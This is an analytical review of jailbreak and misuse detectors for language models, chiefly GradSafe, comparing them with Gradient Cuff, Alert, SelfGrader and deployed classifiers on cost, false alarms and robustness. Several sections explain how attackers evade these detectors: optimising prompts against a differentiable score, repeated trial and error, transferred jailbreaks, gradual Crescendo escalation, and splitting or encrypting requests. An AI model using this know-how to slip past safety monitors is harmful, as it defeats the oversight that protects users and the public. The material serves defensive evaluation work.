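GradSafe caught the ordinary version of this attack 71% of the time, so the attacker's knowledge of the detector made a large difference. The 0% on Vicuna is weaker evidence about adaptation, because GradSafe worked poorly on Vicuna anyway. Its average AUROC over ten ordinary attacks was 0.380 on Vicuna, which is worse than guessing, and 0.813 on Llama-2. Hangtao Zhang and colleagues list Gradient Cuff as robust to adaptive attacks but didn't include it in this test.

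MTK did much better than the rest, but there are reasons for caution. Its designers chose the attacks on it and acknowledge that stronger ones may exist. The results may also come from very few prompts. For two of the three attacks they tried, 17 of the 18 detection rates, including the 76% in the table, are multiples of 1/21 after rounding. That suggests about 21 prompts per setting, although the designers describe a test set with 500 jailbreaks. In the independent test by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK missed most of one family of attacks at a similar false positive rate, even though those attackers weren't targeting it.

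### Why a differentiable gate invites optimisation

If a detector's score is a differentiable function of the prompt's embeddings, an attacker with the model's weights can calculate which changes to the prompt will lower the score. GradSafe's score is differentiable in this way. Because it is built from gradients, differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software can compute.

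The attacker can also choose from about 10⁴⁵ sequences of just ten tokens, because Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The attacker needs only one sequence that makes the model comply without getting a high score from the detector. GradSafe averages roughly 200,000 similarities into one number, so the attacker only has to lower the average.

Attackers who adapt to the detector also change how its score can be interpreted. A high similarity to unsafe gradients may be good evidence of misuse among people who have never heard of GradSafe, but a low score is no longer good evidence that a prompt is safe once attackers select their prompts for low scores.

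Scores that an attacker can't differentiate are harder to optimise against. MTK's ranks and Gradient Cuff's sampled replies are both of this kind, which may partly explain why they held up better. But an attacker can still optimise a differentiable stand-in for the score, or try many prompts and keep what works. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer. Gradient Cuff's verdict also depends on random replies and random vectors, so a borderline prompt that it rejects once may pass if the attacker sends it again.

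### Secrecy, retraining and combination

Keeping the model's weights secret prevents an attacker from calculating the score's derivatives directly, which would have stopped the attack on GradSafe in the form that Hangtao Zhang and colleagues used. But secrecy wouldn't have prevented the largest drop in Hu and colleagues' test, which came from an adapted PAIR attack that needed only the guarded system's replies. The adapted GCG attack needed both the weights and details of the detector, and it hardly changed the results. Attacks can also transfer between models. Jailbreaks that Hu and colleagues had developed on Vicuna avoided a refusal 11% of the time on Gemma-7B and 24% on Qwen2-7B, neither of which had a detector. An operator can make trial and error harder by limiting repeated attempts or by sending suspicious prompts for review without telling the user.

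Retraining can stop an existing attack from working, and GradSafe is unusually easy to update because it needs only a few example prompts. But it is unclear whether new examples would stop an old attack. GradSafe's accuracy depended only somewhat on which unsafe examples it used, possibly because different examples give similar reference gradients. If so, a prompt that evades one version may well evade the next. In Hangtao Zhang and colleagues' retraining results, which concern false alarms rather than adaptive attacks, every retrained detector had fewer false alarms on OR-Bench, but all except SelfDefend also caught fewer jailbreaks.

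Combining detectors helps most when they miss different attacks. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks independently, together they miss 1%, though they also raise more false alarms than either would alone. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that Gradient Cuff could complement some language-model guards. One adaptive attack got past Gradient Cuff 48% of the time but past GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it decides, only 2%. Against the strongest multi-turn attack, Gradient Cuff let through 71% and GuardReasoner 96%. These figures come from attacks on one guardrail at a time, and an attacker facing both could adapt to both.

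Adding another defence can make detection worse. Hu and colleagues combined Gradient Cuff with a system prompt that reminds the model to behave responsibly. On Llama-2, the combination stopped 92.0% of attacks with 12.6% false positives, while Gradient Cuff alone, set to the same target, stopped 96.8% with 7.0%. The two defences are not independent, because the reminder changes how readily the model refuses, which is what Gradient Cuff measures.

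## Tests on realistic conversations

Someone who wants dangerous help from a chatbot can spread the request over several messages, none of them alarming by itself. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, September 2026) tests GradSafe on such conversations and on ordinary ones. Minghong Fang, one of the paper's four authors, also helped design GradSafe, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the poor results.

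### Scoring a conversation

Sheta and colleagues kept GradSafe's comparison with its unsafe reference gradient and varied only the text it scores. They discarded the model's replies, slid a window over the user's messages, and scored each window as a single prompt. The conversation's score was the highest window score. With a window of three messages, a five-message conversation gives five texts: message 1, messages 1–2, messages 1–3, messages 2–4 and messages 3–5. A window of one scores every message separately. "Accumulated" scoring instead joins all the user's messages into one text and scores it once.

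Taking the highest score lets the detector flag an attack from a single bad window, but it also makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If each benign message independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the detector would flag about 2% of two-message conversations and nearly 10% of ten-message ones.

The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, from the MHJ collection. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 183 of the benign conversations, mostly two messages long, about subjects such as cooking and travel. The other 2,000 were real conversations from WildChat, sampled to match the attacks in length. The gradients came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model.

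### Synthetic and real traffic

The last column shows how many benign conversations the detector flagged at the threshold that worked best on the synthetic set.

| Benign conversations | Text scored | AUROC | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Three-message windows | 0.984 | 8.7% |
| Real | Three-message windows | 0.761 | 90.9% |
| Synthetic | All messages at once | 0.978 | 15.3% |
| Real | All messages at once | 0.738 | 90.7% |

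With three-message windows and the synthetic threshold, the detector caught about 525 of the 537 attacks (98%) and wrongly flagged 16 of the 183 benign synthetic conversations. But it also flagged 1,817 of the 2,000 benign WildChat conversations (91%), so a flag was almost no evidence of an attack.

Part of the problem is that Sheta and colleagues chose the threshold by maximising F1 on a set in which three quarters of the conversations were attacks. Flagging everything in that set would give an F1 of 0.85, so the method favours low thresholds. The synthetic threshold they report for Llama 3.1 is a cosine of only 0.0205, while Xie and colleagues used 0.25 with Llama-2. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer real conversations but also missed more attacks. The fall in AUROC shows that the scores themselves also separated the two groups less well.

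The real conversations were also longer than the synthetic ones, and length alone gives a conversation more chances to reach a high score. The drop from 0.98 to 0.76 therefore reflects both realistic content and greater length. A synthetic set with the same lengths as the attacks would have separated the two effects.

Some of the "benign" WildChat conversations weren't benign. A manual check found jailbreak templates and role-play apparently meant to test the model's safeguards, and Sheta and colleagues kept these because real traffic contains them. They don't say how many there were, but a rough calculation suggests that mislabelling can't explain much of the drop. Suppose a share c of the benign set consists of hidden attacks that score like the labelled ones, and the detector would have an AUROC of A without them. The measured AUROC is then

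(1 − c) × A + c × 0.5

If c is 10%, a measured value of 0.76 means that A is 0.79. For mislabelling alone to lower the value from 0.98 to 0.76, about 45% of the WildChat sample would have to be attacks.

Other detectors have had a milder form of the trouble with thresholds seen in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on WildChat. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calibrated several conversation-level detectors on its own benchmark, then applied them to about 1,000 real conversations from the ShareGPT collection. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the detector and the version of the benchmark. This test was much easier, because a keyword filter had first removed known unsafe conversations from ShareGPT. Still, the results suggest that moving from synthetic to real data doesn't inevitably produce a false alarm rate of 91%.

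### One correct flag in 200

GradSafe did best on real conversations when it scored each message separately, with an AUROC of 0.810. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations, it caught 50.8% of the attacks.

Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are attacks. The detector catches 51 of the attacks and flags 9,990 of the benign conversations, so

precision = 51 / (51 + 9,990) ≈ 0.5%

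About one flag in 200 is correct, and 49 attacks get through. If attacks were ten times as common, about one flag in 20 would be correct. At the original attack rate, with the same share of attacks caught, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.05% for half the flags to be correct. A threshold that strict would almost certainly catch far fewer attacks.

A flagged conversation is still five times as likely to be an attack as an average one. That could help decide which conversations to put through a more resource-intensive check, but it is far from enough to justify blocking them.

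The calculation may be slightly unfair to GradSafe. The WildChat sample left out conversations with only one user message, which have the fewest chances to cause a false alarm, and unlabelled attacks in the sample count as errors when the detector flags them. However, the 10% threshold was fitted and tested on the same conversations, which favours GradSafe. An operator would have to set the threshold on past traffic, and new traffic might differ.

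### Why more context made detection worse

On Llama 3.1, the detector did not need several turns to detect multi-turn attacks. The table gives AUROCs against the real conversations for the MHJ attacks and two further tests described below.

| Messages scored together | MHJ, Llama 3.1 | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 | MHJ, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
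| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

Short windows did better even in long conversations. Among conversations with seven or more user messages, windows of one or two had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for accumulated scoring.

Sheta and colleagues explain this by dilution. GradSafe's loss covers only the fixed reply, but most of the model's weight matrices act on every token in the window, so their gradients are sums over all those tokens. Benign messages add terms that have nothing to do with the unsafe reference. As a simple illustration, suppose that the harmful message contributes a vector of length 1 along the reference, and that each benign message contributes a vector of length 1 at right angles to the reference and to the others. With k benign messages in the window, the cosine is

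1 / √(1 + k)

which is 1 for the harmful message alone, 0.58 with two benign messages and 0.38 with six.

Dilution fits the MHJ results well but leaves at least one unexplained. MHJ labels each attack by its main tactic. If the score depends on the message that comes closest to stating the harmful goal, direct requests should be the easiest to detect, but with single messages they were the hardest, at 0.76. Attacks that reframed the request and a small group labelled "injection" were both at 0.90.

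### Attacks that escalate gradually

Crescendo is an automated attack that starts with a harmless question and moves towards a harmful goal in small steps, building on the model's replies. Sheta and colleagues ran it against Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful goals, using a larger model as the attacker. It succeeded on 149 of them. The other 51 runs crashed because the attacker's prompt became too long for the software.

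When GradSafe scored the successful conversations one message at a time, its AUROC was 0.502, no better than guessing. With three-message windows it was 0.305, so a successful attack usually scored lower than an ordinary conversation, even though nobody had designed these attacks to evade GradSafe.

The crashed runs happen to provide a useful comparison. For each of them, only the original harmful goal remained, written as a single plain request. Adding these 51 requests to the 149 successful attacks raised the single-message AUROC from 0.502 to 0.586. AUROC is an average over the positive cases, so the plain requests alone must have had an AUROC of about

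(200 × 0.586 − 149 × 0.502) / 51 ≈ 0.83

GradSafe could recognise the goals reasonably well when they were stated openly, a signal that Crescendo removed. Its score of 0.83 on these open requests was still far from the near-perfect separation on synthetic data, which suggests that even blunt requests are harder to detect in real conversations.

Sheta and colleagues give four reasons for the failure. Crescendo's messages are formal and neutral, unlike the prompts behind the reference gradient. The harmful content usually appears in the model's reply, which the detector doesn't receive. Early benign messages dilute any remaining signal. Finally, real users sometimes write about violent, emotional or politically sensitive subjects, which may produce gradients more like the unsafe reference than Crescendo's polished questions do.

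Dilution can't be the main reason, because the AUROC was also at chance when the detector scored each message separately, which avoids dilution. Dilution also can't easily push the AUROC below chance, because benign windows contain just as much unrelated text. The fourth reason better explains the values near 0.3.

Conversation length may be another factor. The successful attacks had a median of three user messages, while 63% of the WildChat conversations had at least four, because that sample had been matched to MHJ. The benign conversations therefore had more windows over which to take the maximum score. However, accumulated scoring doesn't use a maximum, and its AUROC was also only 0.316.

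The way the attacks were selected may also have lowered GradSafe's scores. The Crescendo set includes only conversations in which Llama 3.1 complied, and GradSafe used the same model's gradients. If GradSafe partly measures how close the model is to refusing, as suspected earlier, attacks that the model didn't refuse would tend to score low.

Reading the replies as well would address the second reason, but other evidence suggests it isn't a complete solution. Wang and colleagues tested three guard models that read both the user's messages and the model's replies. Without a guard, ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, got a harmful answer from Llama-3-8B 22.7% of the time. The guards reduced this to between 10.7% and 22.3%. Against a stronger multi-turn attack, all three failed at least 95% of the time.

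Sheta and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3 on the user's messages alone. Its AUROC was 0.45 on MHJ and 0.15 on Crescendo with three-message windows. Its best F1 on MHJ, 0.349, equals that of a detector that flags every conversation. These figures don't show that GradSafe is better than current guard models, because Llama Guard is meant to classify prompts and replies by type of harm, and here it had to detect a hidden intention without the replies. MHJ contains only the attackers' messages, so *Conf-Guard* (2026), a later detector tested on MHJ and WildChat, used a model to generate the missing replies.

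### Qwen and three attempted repairs

The second model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with its own reference gradient and selection of weights. GradSafe barely worked on it. The best AUROC was 0.591, from accumulated scoring, and every window size gave an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.58.

Accumulated scoring had the lowest or nearly the lowest AUROC on Llama and the highest on Qwen, so Sheta and colleagues conclude that the dilution account doesn't extend to Qwen. That is reasonable given the AUROCs, but the reversal depends on the measure. At a 10% false positive rate, single messages did best on Qwen, catching 14.5% of attacks, while accumulated scoring caught 9.7%, slightly fewer than random flagging would. Shorter windows were therefore better on both models at the low false positive rates an operator would care about. With so little signal on Qwen, neither ordering is strong evidence about dilution.

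The synthetic threshold from Llama didn't transfer either. On Qwen, it flagged 39% of real conversations with accumulated scoring and 83% with single-message scoring.

With only two models tested, of seven and eight billion parameters, it is hard to tell which is typical. The Qwen result also comes from a single reference gradient, and a different set of unsafe examples might have worked better.

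Sheta and colleagues tried three ways to rescue the three-message version on Llama:

- **Subtracting the context.** They compared each window's score with a baseline for its context, in three variants. The AUROC fell from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717.
- **Removing benign directions.** They estimated the gradient directions typical of benign conversations and deleted them before computing the cosine. On a pilot set of 120 attacks and 120 benign conversations, the AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.704.
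- **A multi-turn reference.** They built the reference gradient from multi-turn attacks instead of single prompts. The AUROC went from 0.781 to 0.751, but on only 20 attacks and 20 benign conversations, too few for such a small difference to mean anything.

The first two repairs removed the directions associated with benign context, which made detection worse. Removing them should have helped if benign context only added noise in directions of its own, so the gradients of benign and harmful conversations probably overlap in the directions that matter for detection. None of the repairs reached the 0.810 that the unmodified detector got on the full data by scoring one message at a time.

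### Other re-tests of GradSafe

Several groups have tested GradSafe on single prompts and on other multi-turn attacks, with results that range from excellent to useless.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a benign one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a prompt about how bomb technology had evolved. GradSafe, using Llama-2's gradients and the usual threshold of 0.25, caught 97% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 12% of the benign ones. Llama Guard did slightly better, catching 96% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 6% of the benign ones.

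Xin and colleagues then disguised the harmful prompts with ten kinds of jailbreak. GradSafe caught over 90% of the prompts from AdvPrompter, which adds a readable phrase to the request, but only 8% to 26% of those from DrAttack, which splits the request into pieces. It caught none from CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and presents it as a programming task. Xin and colleagues attribute these failures to the fact that GradSafe relies on the prompt being meaningful and "Sure" being a plausible answer to it.

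They also report that GradSafe caught 97% of Crescendo attacks, which seems to contradict the result of Sheta and colleagues. Comparing all six filters suggests an explanation. (PromptGuard and InjecGuard are small classifiers for jailbreaks and injections, and o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model.)

| Filter | Plain harmful prompts caught | Crescendo caught, GPT-4 Turbo | Crescendo caught, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
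| OpenAI Moderation API | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 45% | 46% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| o3 | 99% | 96% | 98% |

The text the filters scored was probably close to the original request, because six very different filters would be unlikely to have the same success on a gradual, disguised conversation as on the blunt request behind it. If so, the 97% should be grouped with the results for the plain requests from the crashed runs, not with those for the successful conversations. The test also had no benign conversations, so it couldn't have revealed false alarms like those on WildChat.

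GradSafe seems to depend heavily on the model that supplies the gradients. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tested it on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive story, such as a screenplay about cheating in an exam. It caught 37% with Llama-3-8B, 5% with Mistral-7B and 3% with Vicuna-7B. Wang and colleagues found that 64% of attacks got past GradSafe on Llama-3-8B and 99.5% on Vicuna-13B. They attribute this to Vicuna's weaker safety training, which fits the idea that GradSafe detects a trace left by that training. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports more favourable results on jailbreaks transferred from other models, with GradSafe scoring 0.86 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

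*HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports a test of GradSafe in which the server computes on encrypted prompts that it can't read. The encryption had little effect on accuracy, since 99.7% of decisions were the same without it. The test used the same model and the same six attack collections as Wang and colleagues, so it is more a replication than new evidence. For five of the collections, the share of attacks that got past GradSafe was within a percentage point of what Wang and colleagues found. For ActorAttack, it was 99.8%, compared with 86.3% in their test, perhaps because the two groups presented the conversations differently. GradSafe wrongly flagged 3 of 1,805 benign prompts.

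In the same test, nearly all the attacks GradSafe blocked were ones that Llama-3-8B would not have answered harmfully anyway. Of the 2,215 attacks, GradSafe flagged about 607, and 297 produced a harmful answer when there was no guardrail. Only three attacks were in both groups. The overlap would have been about 71 if GradSafe had flagged successful and unsuccessful attacks of each type at the same rate. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet. GradSafe flagged 40% of them, but the share that worked fell only from 7.8% to 7.7%.

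This is the strongest evidence so far that GradSafe largely repeats the model's own judgement. Its flags could still help an operator notice accounts that keep trying jailbreaks, even if the attempts fail. But the operator can already find many of those attempts by counting refusals, which doesn't require a backward pass.

### Comparison with the image results

The failures on conversations resemble those on image benchmarks. GradNorm did much worse on CIFAR-10 when the network changed, as GradSafe did on Qwen and Vicuna. GradSafe did worse on real conversations, much as most detectors in OpenOOD did worse on unusual but legitimate photographs. Some gradient scores ranked unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones, as GradSafe did with Crescendo. GradNorm and GradSafe use different formulas, but both depend on patterns that training happened to leave in a particular network, and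 neither has a threshold that stays valid when the benign inputs change.

Dauncey and colleagues' image detector worked better on batches than on single images, probably because every image in a batch came from the same unfamiliar source. GradSafe did worse on Llama when several messages were joined. In a multi-turn attack, by contrast with those batches, most of the messages may be harmless.

A Crescendo conversation can also succeed without the user writing anything harmful, and a better way of comparing gradients can't recover information that the user's messages don't contain. The image tests don't have this problem, because the unfamiliar animal is visible in the photograph that the detector scores.

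## Cost, access and what deployed monitors use

GradSafe took 3.23 seconds to check a prompt for Llama-3-8B, almost four times as long as the model took to respond with no defence. Zikai Zhang and colleagues measured this in their tests of SelfGrader, a detector that needs only the model's output probabilities. A company that screens every prompt would add this delay to benign prompts too, so a gradient score would have to detect misuse considerably better than faster monitors do to be worth running.

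### What a backward pass costs

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights. In the backward pass, it does two multiplications of the same size, one to pass the error signal to the previous layer and one to compute the gradient of its own weights. A backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, and a gradient score, which needs both passes, takes about three times as much.

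A model processes 1,500 tokens to answer a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token reply. A separate gradient check of the prompt takes as much computation as processing another 3,000 tokens, which triples the total. If the detector can share the model's forward pass, the check adds the equivalent of 2,000 tokens instead. The delay should grow less than the computation, because hardware processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but generates a reply one token at a time.

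Memory is a bigger obstacle. The backward pass needs the intermediate results from every layer, which for Llama-2-7B take very roughly 5 megabytes per token. Ordinary generation keeps about a tenth of that. The gradient takes another 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, although a detector can process it one layer at a time. The stored reference gradient also takes memory.

The table gives some of Zikai Zhang and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3-8B. The last column is the share of attacks that got past the detector, averaged over six types of attack.

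| Detector | Added time | Added memory | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 3.23 s | 50.6 GB | 63% |
| Gradient Cuff | 39.76 s | 1.8 GB | 8% |
| Llama Guard, prompts only | 0.71 s | 22.2 GB | 70% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.28 s | 1.1 GB | 41% |
| SelfGrader | 0.77 s | 0.6 GB | 3% |

GradSafe needed more than 48 gigabytes of extra memory, which exceeds the capacity of one of the graphics cards used in the tests. Gradient Cuff needs little memory but up to 110 model calls per prompt. The timings also depend on the implementation, since Prompt Guard is a very small classifier and should be much faster than Llama Guard. GradSafe again mostly stopped attacks that would have failed anyway. It blocked 37% of attacks, but the share that produced a harmful answer fell only from 9.98% to 9.80%.

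A gradient check also fits poorly with the software that companies use to serve models. This software keeps some results from earlier messages and reuses them when the user replies, but it discards others that a gradient over the whole conversation needs, so the detector has to process the earlier messages again. Serving software also runs many users' prompts together. An ordinary backward pass would add up their gradients, and separating them takes extra computation or a separate pass for each prompt. Many operators also compress the weights to low precision, and the fast code for compressed weights often supports only forward passes.

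### Cheaper gradients

Restricting the gradient to the last few layers avoids much of the computation, because the backward pass starts at the output and can stop early. For the last 5 of 32 layers, the backward pass takes 2 × 5/32, or about 0.3 forward passes. Including the forward pass itself, the total falls from 3 to 1.3, and the detector has to keep intermediate results for only five layers. Using the first five layers saves much less, with a total of about 2.2, because the error signal still has to travel back through all the others.

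Grad Detect kept nearly all its accuracy when it used only the last five layers, but it was built to predict whether a model will answer correctly rather than detect misuse. SafeQuant, which detects unsafe prompts, also uses the last five layers.

Some scores could avoid the backward pass altogether. The dot product of a prompt's gradient g with a reference gradient r is the rate at which the loss changes as the weights θ move in the direction r. For a small step ε,

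g · r ≈ [loss(θ + εr) − loss(θ)] / ε

An operator could therefore run the prompt through the model and through a copy with slightly shifted weights, then compare the losses. That takes two forward passes and a second copy of the weights. Rounding errors could hide the small difference in loss. The comparison also gives only one number for the whole gradient, and GradSafe did worse when Xie and colleagues reduced its comparisons to a single cosine.

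### Who can run these detectors

Computing a parameter gradient requires the model's weights, but a customer using a model through an online interface receives only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Gradient Cuff doesn't need a backward pass, but it adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, which a text interface doesn't allow. Only the model's developer, or someone running an open-weight model, can therefore use these detectors on the model that generates the responses.

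Detectors that use hidden states also need access to the model's internals, but guard models that use only text do not. A customer of a closed model can screen prompts using gradients from a small open one. However, GradSafe's score seems to depend on how close the small model comes to refusing, and a larger model with different safety training may behave quite differently.

### Detectors that need only forward passes

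Four detectors from 2026 show what an operator can get without gradients.

| Detector | What it uses | False positives | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCF | Changes between layers | 12.5–22%, with a 10% target | Under 0.1% of throughput |
| Alert | Values inside the fourth layer | 3 of 39 prompts on XSTest | Small classifiers |
| TrajGuard | Hidden states during the reply | 1.5% on XSTest, beyond the model's own refusals | 5.2 ms per token |
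| SelfGrader | Probabilities of numerical grades | 1.9% | 0.77 s per prompt |

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes LCF, a method that measures how much the hidden state at the prompt's last token changes from each layer to the next. It divides each component of the change by its usual variation on 200 clean examples, much as a diagonal Fisher norm does for gradients. It then combines the layers' results into one distance, allowing for correlations between layers.

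Across four models, LCF detected 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks. It also detected every prompt injection that asked for an unrelated text task. Injected code was harder to detect when the task itself involved code, and LCF detected only 43% of those cases on Llama-3-8B.

Min and colleagues also tested harmful requests without jailbreaks, which helps to show whether misuse alone is anomalous. LCF flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. The false positive rate in the jailbreak tests was between 13% and 22%, so the Llama result may be little better than chance. The Qwen result may partly reflect differences in style between the requests and the clean examples. Min and colleagues found that a threshold set on general instructions didn't transfer to email or programming tasks. Even a 13% false positive rate is over 30 times the 0.38% of production traffic that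 Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers refused.

Each layer in these models has a block that computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them entry by entry. A large value in one list disappears if the matching value in the other is close to zero, so *Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reads both lists before the multiplication. It also gives less weight to tokens that look unlike normal text. It trains a small classifier on each list, using benign and plainly harmful prompts but no jailbreaks, and averages the two predictions.

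A disguised prompt may look benign until the model starts to answer it, so *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden state at each new token with typical benign and harmful states. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges the text so far.

On safe prompts, the hidden-state score alone raised the refusal rate by 18.4 percentage points, and adding the judge cut that increase to 1.0 point. The system called the judge 0.06 times per prompt on ordinary instructions and 0.47 times on XSTest. It intervened after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but after 86 on average for one type. A service that displays replies as the model writes them would have to delay the text or risk showing part of a harmful answer.

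**SelfGrader.** Zikai Zhang and colleagues ask a model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100, then separately how benign it is. Instead of using the grade the model would write, they average the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. If the average malicious grade is 80 and the average benign grade is 30, the score is

½ × 80 + ½ × (100 − 30) = 75

and SelfGrader flags anything above 50. Without the benign grade, the false positive rate rose from 1.9% to 29.3%. The method needs extra forward passes over a prompt that includes worked examples, but no hidden states. A customer can therefore run it with a separate open model.

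### Gradients and hidden states on the same prompts

Lin and colleagues tested GradSafe, Gradient Cuff and Alert on the same prompts. Their tables give only accuracy and F1, which are enough to recover the counts. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on XSTest. AutoDAN and Adaptive Attack optimise a prompt automatically, and CodeChameleon encrypts it.

| Detector | AutoDAN caught (of 40) | Adaptive Attack caught (of 40) | CodeChameleon caught (of 40) | Benign flagged (of 39) |
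|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient Cuff | 40 | 31 | 1 | 5 |
| Alert | 40 | 40 | 40 | 3 |

GradSafe missed attacks here, and a lower threshold might have caught more of them. Gradient Cuff's threshold seems to have caused the opposite error, false positives, on a different model, Mistral-7B. On prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, Gradient Cuff flagged 55 of the 63 benign prompts and none of the 63 CodeChameleon attacks.

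GradSafe's average accuracy over all the tests was 59% on Llama 3, 55% on Vicuna and 53% on Mistral. Guessing gives about 50%. On the same three models, Gradient Cuff averaged 74%, 80% and 26%, and Alert averaged 96%, 90% and 94%.

Alert's designers ran these tests themselves, and 39 benign prompts are too few to give a precise false positive rate. Alert could also have done well partly because it recognised the attacks' unusual form, since the benign prompts weren't wrapped in the same templates. But the tests do include gradient methods at their published settings, and MTK's designers also found that several hidden-state detectors outperformed GradSafe. None of these comparisons suggests that gradients contain enough extra information to justify a backward pass.

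### Scoring many prompts together

A signal too weak to classify one prompt can still show that a group of prompts is unusual. Suppose attack prompts score one standard deviation higher than benign ones on average, which for normally distributed scores gives an AUROC of 0.76. In a batch of n prompts, if a share ρ are attacks, the average score rises by ρ, while its random variation shrinks to about 1/√n. The rise is three times the random variation when

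n = 9/ρ²

A batch needs nine prompts if all of them come from an attacker, 900 if one in ten does, and nine million if one in 1,000 does. Pooling is therefore much more useful for prompts from one suspicious account than for a service's whole traffic.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested pooling on a different kind of misuse, in which a customer copies a model by collecting its answers to many ordinary-looking questions. They convert each question to an embedding and compare a window of 1,500 questions with benign windows. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is

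average similarity within the window + average similarity within the benign set − 2 × average similarity between them

The test statistic is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the test caught 59% of windows in which 5% of the questions were attacks, 94% when 10% were attacks, and all of them when 25% were. These rates are for whole windows, so a flagged window still has to be searched for the attacker's questions.

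A harmless change in traffic can also trigger the alarm. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tries to define more narrowly which changes matter. It tests a stream of prompts for attacks from a source missing from the calibration data and treats a switch between two known sources as normal.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) compares hidden states from a batch of traffic with those from attack-free traffic. Its test detected jailbreaks better than standard two-sample tests. The jailbreaks formed two groups, direct requests and requests inside an elaborate framework, whose directions were nearly perpendicular. If gradients behave similarly, a single reference direction would summarize both groups poorly.

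Neither of these batch tests uses gradients, but an operator could compute a gradient score for a whole batch without separating the gradients of individual inputs, because an ordinary backward pass already adds them up. Dauncey and colleagues' image results with batches of five suggest that scoring inputs in batches can help when the unfamiliar inputs share a source.

### What developers say they run

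Developers' published descriptions of their misuse monitors involve trained classifiers, probes on hidden states and language models that review text.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to recognise prohibited biology tasks and harmful outputs. When a classifier flags something, a less capable model takes over the conversation. Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It later rewrote the rules that define prohibited content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85% in its tests. If the removed cases were all harmless, roughly 85% or more of the original switches were false alarms, a much higher share than a company would normally accept.

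Anthropic gives no false positive rate for this classifier. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* quotes an early company figure that fewer than 5% of sessions led to a switch, but that figure counts correct switches as well as mistaken ones. The later Constitutional Classifiers++ combine probes with trained classifiers and send only suspicious exchanges to the stage that needs more computation. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with a baseline classifier that checks whole exchanges.

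Google deployed probes for Gemini that drew on research by Kramár and colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI described a two-stage monitor for biology, in which a fast classifier identifies the topic and a reasoning model judges the content the classifier passes on. All three companies have described using signals that take little compute, reviewers that take much more, or both.

Deployed classifiers have also faced more determined attackers than the gradient detectors have. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with months of paid public attempts to break its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic says it has met its goal for the system to at least match the public's combined efforts.

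Even a good classifier can detect misuse only while it is running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, because a setting meant for internal use had disabled both blocking and logging.

Some newer monitors look for misconduct by the model itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative as models solve more problems without writing out their steps. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that inspect hidden states directly. Monitors in production now use tools that translate these states into text, though the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

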